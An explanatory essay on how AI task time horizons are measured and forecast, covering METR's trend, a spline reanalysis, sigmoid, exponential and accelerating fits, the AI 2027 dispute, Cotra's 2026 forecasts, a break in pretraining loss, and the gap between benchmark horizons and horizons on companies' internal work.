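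METR then plots the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR originally found horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and that the line explained 98% of the variance. METR predicted that within five years AIs would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

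### Replacing the straight line with a spline

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption about difficulty on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline that can bend but never falls as tasks get longer. All the AIs share f and β, and only α differs. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI, which did no better than the straight line. The shared spline probably worked better because it is estimated from all 26 AIs' results, which reduces estimation error.

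A second version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and treats repeated attempts at the same task as partly redundant. If attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so ten attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at ten tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by five-fold cross-validation, keeping related tasks in the same fold. Both spline models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 combinations of four error measures and three ways of weighting the tasks, although for most individual AIs the difference was within the margin of error.

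The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task in this collection is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot in this range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. The horizon estimates barely changed for the strongest AIs. They changed most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

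The reanalysis does not test the exponential trend, because neither model uses release dates. But it suggests that METR's chart may measure something slightly different from what it is labeled as measuring. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities (α) from their second model, the rescaled values matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own new horizons did. The straight-line model may therefore estimate general ability on these tasks, expressed in minutes.

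Errors in the human times also change the levels more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

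### Three curves with the same past

Suppose the best AI today has a horizon of 5 hours, which could have grown under any of three rules. Under exponential growth, the horizon doubles every six months. A logistic curve, or sigmoid, starts out almost exponential but levels off, here at 100 hours. Under the third rule, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the next one takes 4.6 months.

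| Months from today | Logistic | Exponential | Shrinking doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 0.33 hours | 0.31 hours | 0.32 hours |
| −12 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| +12 | 17 | 20 | 37 |
| +24 | 46 | 80 | 640 |
| +36 | 77 | 320 | 115,000 |

Over the past two years the curves differ by less than 20%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in individual horizons. Three years ahead, the forecast horizons are two weeks, two months and more than 50 years of work.

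### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. METR had argued that such a curve would reach its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, only far in the future. In the new fit, it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This is weak evidence for a plateau. The researchers fitted the sigmoid by minimizing squared errors in the horizons themselves, so the newest and largest values dominated the fit. METR minimized errors in the horizons' logarithms, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are.

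Their more detailed model multiplies two sigmoids, one for the capabilities of base models and one for reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly in 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1. They prove that a product of such curves can keep growing rapidly as long as a new technology takes off before the last one levels off. On this view, continued exponential growth requires continued breakthroughs. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

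The simple sigmoid soon failed as a forecast. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which here was around June 2025, when leading models had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours. The fitted ceiling must therefore have been about 3 to 4 hours. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had by then moved to a larger set of tasks, but this probably explains little of the gap, since METR (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The failure rules out that ceiling, but a sigmoid with a much higher one would still fit.

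### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) judged curves by how well they predicted the performance of later models. Epoch fitted eight forms to the early part of each of four records, measured the error over the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. The forms ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date. The records were the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, an index based on the WeirdML coding benchmark, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

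On three of the four, progress had sped up relative to a single straight line. Two straight lines fit best overall, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. For METR's horizons, this means exponential growth that switched to a faster rate. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed such a change, with the doubling time falling from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

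Several curves that accelerate continuously did about as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice between them matters for forecasts because the pair of lines implies no further acceleration after a single switch to a faster rate. The comparison also included no curve that levels off, so it provides little evidence about a plateau. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because its record before reasoning models covers only about a year.

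A trend for the best available model can also hide separate changes at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, argues that progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, possibly because of the same technique. Someone who fits a smooth curve to the overall record may mistake the two speed-ups for continuous acceleration.

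### The dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, drew on a forecasting model that gave substantial weight to shrinking doubling times. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the last column of the table above. If the first takes 4.6 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 46 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. This date is the same whether the horizon starts at five hours or five seconds.

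In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that the model assumed this shape without good justification and that the assumption largely determined the result. The blogger also objected that the curve did not match METR's earlier data when extended backwards. The example shows how this can happen. The exponential and shrinking-doubling curves nearly agree over the past two years, but six years before today the exponential gives a horizon of about 4 seconds and the shrinking-doubling curve about 37 seconds.

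The forecasters replied that past data alone could not determine the curve's shape, and that they expected acceleration for conceptual reasons. An agent that can plan and correct its own work for a month may need few new skills to keep going for two. People can also work on a project indefinitely, so an AI that matched them at everything would have no finite horizon. The forecasters accepted some of titotal's technical corrections and revised their model.

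Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, gives a version of the argument about skills in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Few projects are inherently a year long, she writes, because teams divide them into pieces that take days or weeks. AIs that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by dividing them too. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

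titotal's backward test counts against a curve that has always had the same shape, but not against acceleration that began recently. The argument about skills makes acceleration plausible without supporting a figure of 10% per doubling. Early results ran behind the published curve. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that it put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at that point, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. If the ratio between its two horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was just under one hour.

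### What followed the forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5's five hours gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came a month later. Cotra did not take the number literally, because METR had only 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, and she no longer found it plausible that AIs would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months. In March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

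After adding much longer tasks, METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

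| Source | Best 50% horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid fitted to models up to November 2025 | at most 3–4 hours |
| Long-run exponential trend | under 20 hours |
| Cotra, January | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| Cotra, March | over 100 hours |
| Reported in November | about 40 hours |

The result was at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below her March forecast. An exponential still fit the year well, but only with a doubling time much shorter than the historical seven months. A forecaster who assumed an exponential but kept the historical doubling time would have been too low by at least half. The comparison is approximate because METR had changed its tasks, and the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spanned more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace.

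METR also tested tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend therefore describes tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest for companies to train models on.

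### A break in pretraining loss

The same problem arose in November 2026 with pretraining loss, a base model's error in predicting unseen text before it is trained to reason or carry out tasks. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

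In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter proposes a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. The record would then show a large one-time drop spread over a few models. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, a drop that would take about five years at the old rate. Two years at the old rate would explain only 0.044 of this, but the same difficulties may have lowered the old rate. The next few models should help to separate the explanations, since the decline would slow again after a one-time drop.

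Other measures, including ECI and METR's own index, MCI, did not show the same break. In a note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A bend in the loss curve therefore need not produce a similar bend in time horizons.

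### Horizons on real work

Companies' records of their own research suggest much shorter horizons than METR's tasks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that Naam estimated from the models' ECI scores. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, his estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes.

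The gap is smaller at 50% success. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two to three hours, compared with METR's work week. The horizon also depends on which tasks the analyst counts. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, published in September, described a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days.

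Part of the gap at 80% may come from the logistic formula, which assumes that success approaches 100% on short enough tasks. Naam lists impossible tasks among his critics' objections. If 15% of real tasks are impossible at any length, for instance because the instructions are wrong, an AI has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With GPT-5's slope, this would make the 80% horizon about 5.5 times shorter, even though the AI is no less able. That could explain a large part of a 33-fold gap, but not all of it.

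The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it is stable. If real-work horizons were always one thirty-third as long as METR's, they would double equally fast and lag by about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a different long-run rate, but it is good evidence against treating METR's horizon as the length of ordinary work that an AI can do unsupervised.

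### Why a spline cannot choose the future curve

Nguyen and Fithian's spline revealed the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes because METR had tested many tasks within that range and on both sides of it. The longest of the 228 tasks in their analysis take people about 30 hours. Beyond that length, their type of spline continues in a straight line by construction. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow that line, and they sketch a hypothetical curve with new bends beyond one day.

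Such bends in the difficulty curve beyond 30 hours would change how fast horizons grow even if AIs' abilities improved at a steady rate. If month-long projects are little harder than week-long ones, as Cotra's argument about dividing up work suggests, the curve is flat there and horizons will grow rapidly, possibly faster than exponentially. If long projects require judgment that AIs lack, the curve is steep and horizons will nearly stall, which could look like a plateau.

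Fitting a spline to horizons over time would not avoid the problem. A spline that continues in a straight line on a logarithmic scale forecasts exponential growth at the latest rate, even if the true curve is a sigmoid about to level off.

The past record is also not enough to choose between the curves. In the earlier example, the exponential and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours typically differ by about a twentieth of a doubling over the past two years. If the errors in the estimated horizons are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, even the best possible test has only about a 58% chance of picking the right curve from 15 models. Two years later, the curves differ by 0.8 of a doubling, and the best possible test would have a 79% chance of picking the right one from a single new model.

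Until then, a forecaster has to choose a curve by reasoning about what drives progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra considers the possibility that AIs speed up the research that produces better AIs. If that acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In Ge, Bastani and Bastani's model, by contrast, growth levels off unless a new technology replaces reasoning as the source of gains. Directly measuring how much AIs speed up research, and how much additional reasoning training still improves them, would test these mechanisms sooner than collecting more points on the same chart.
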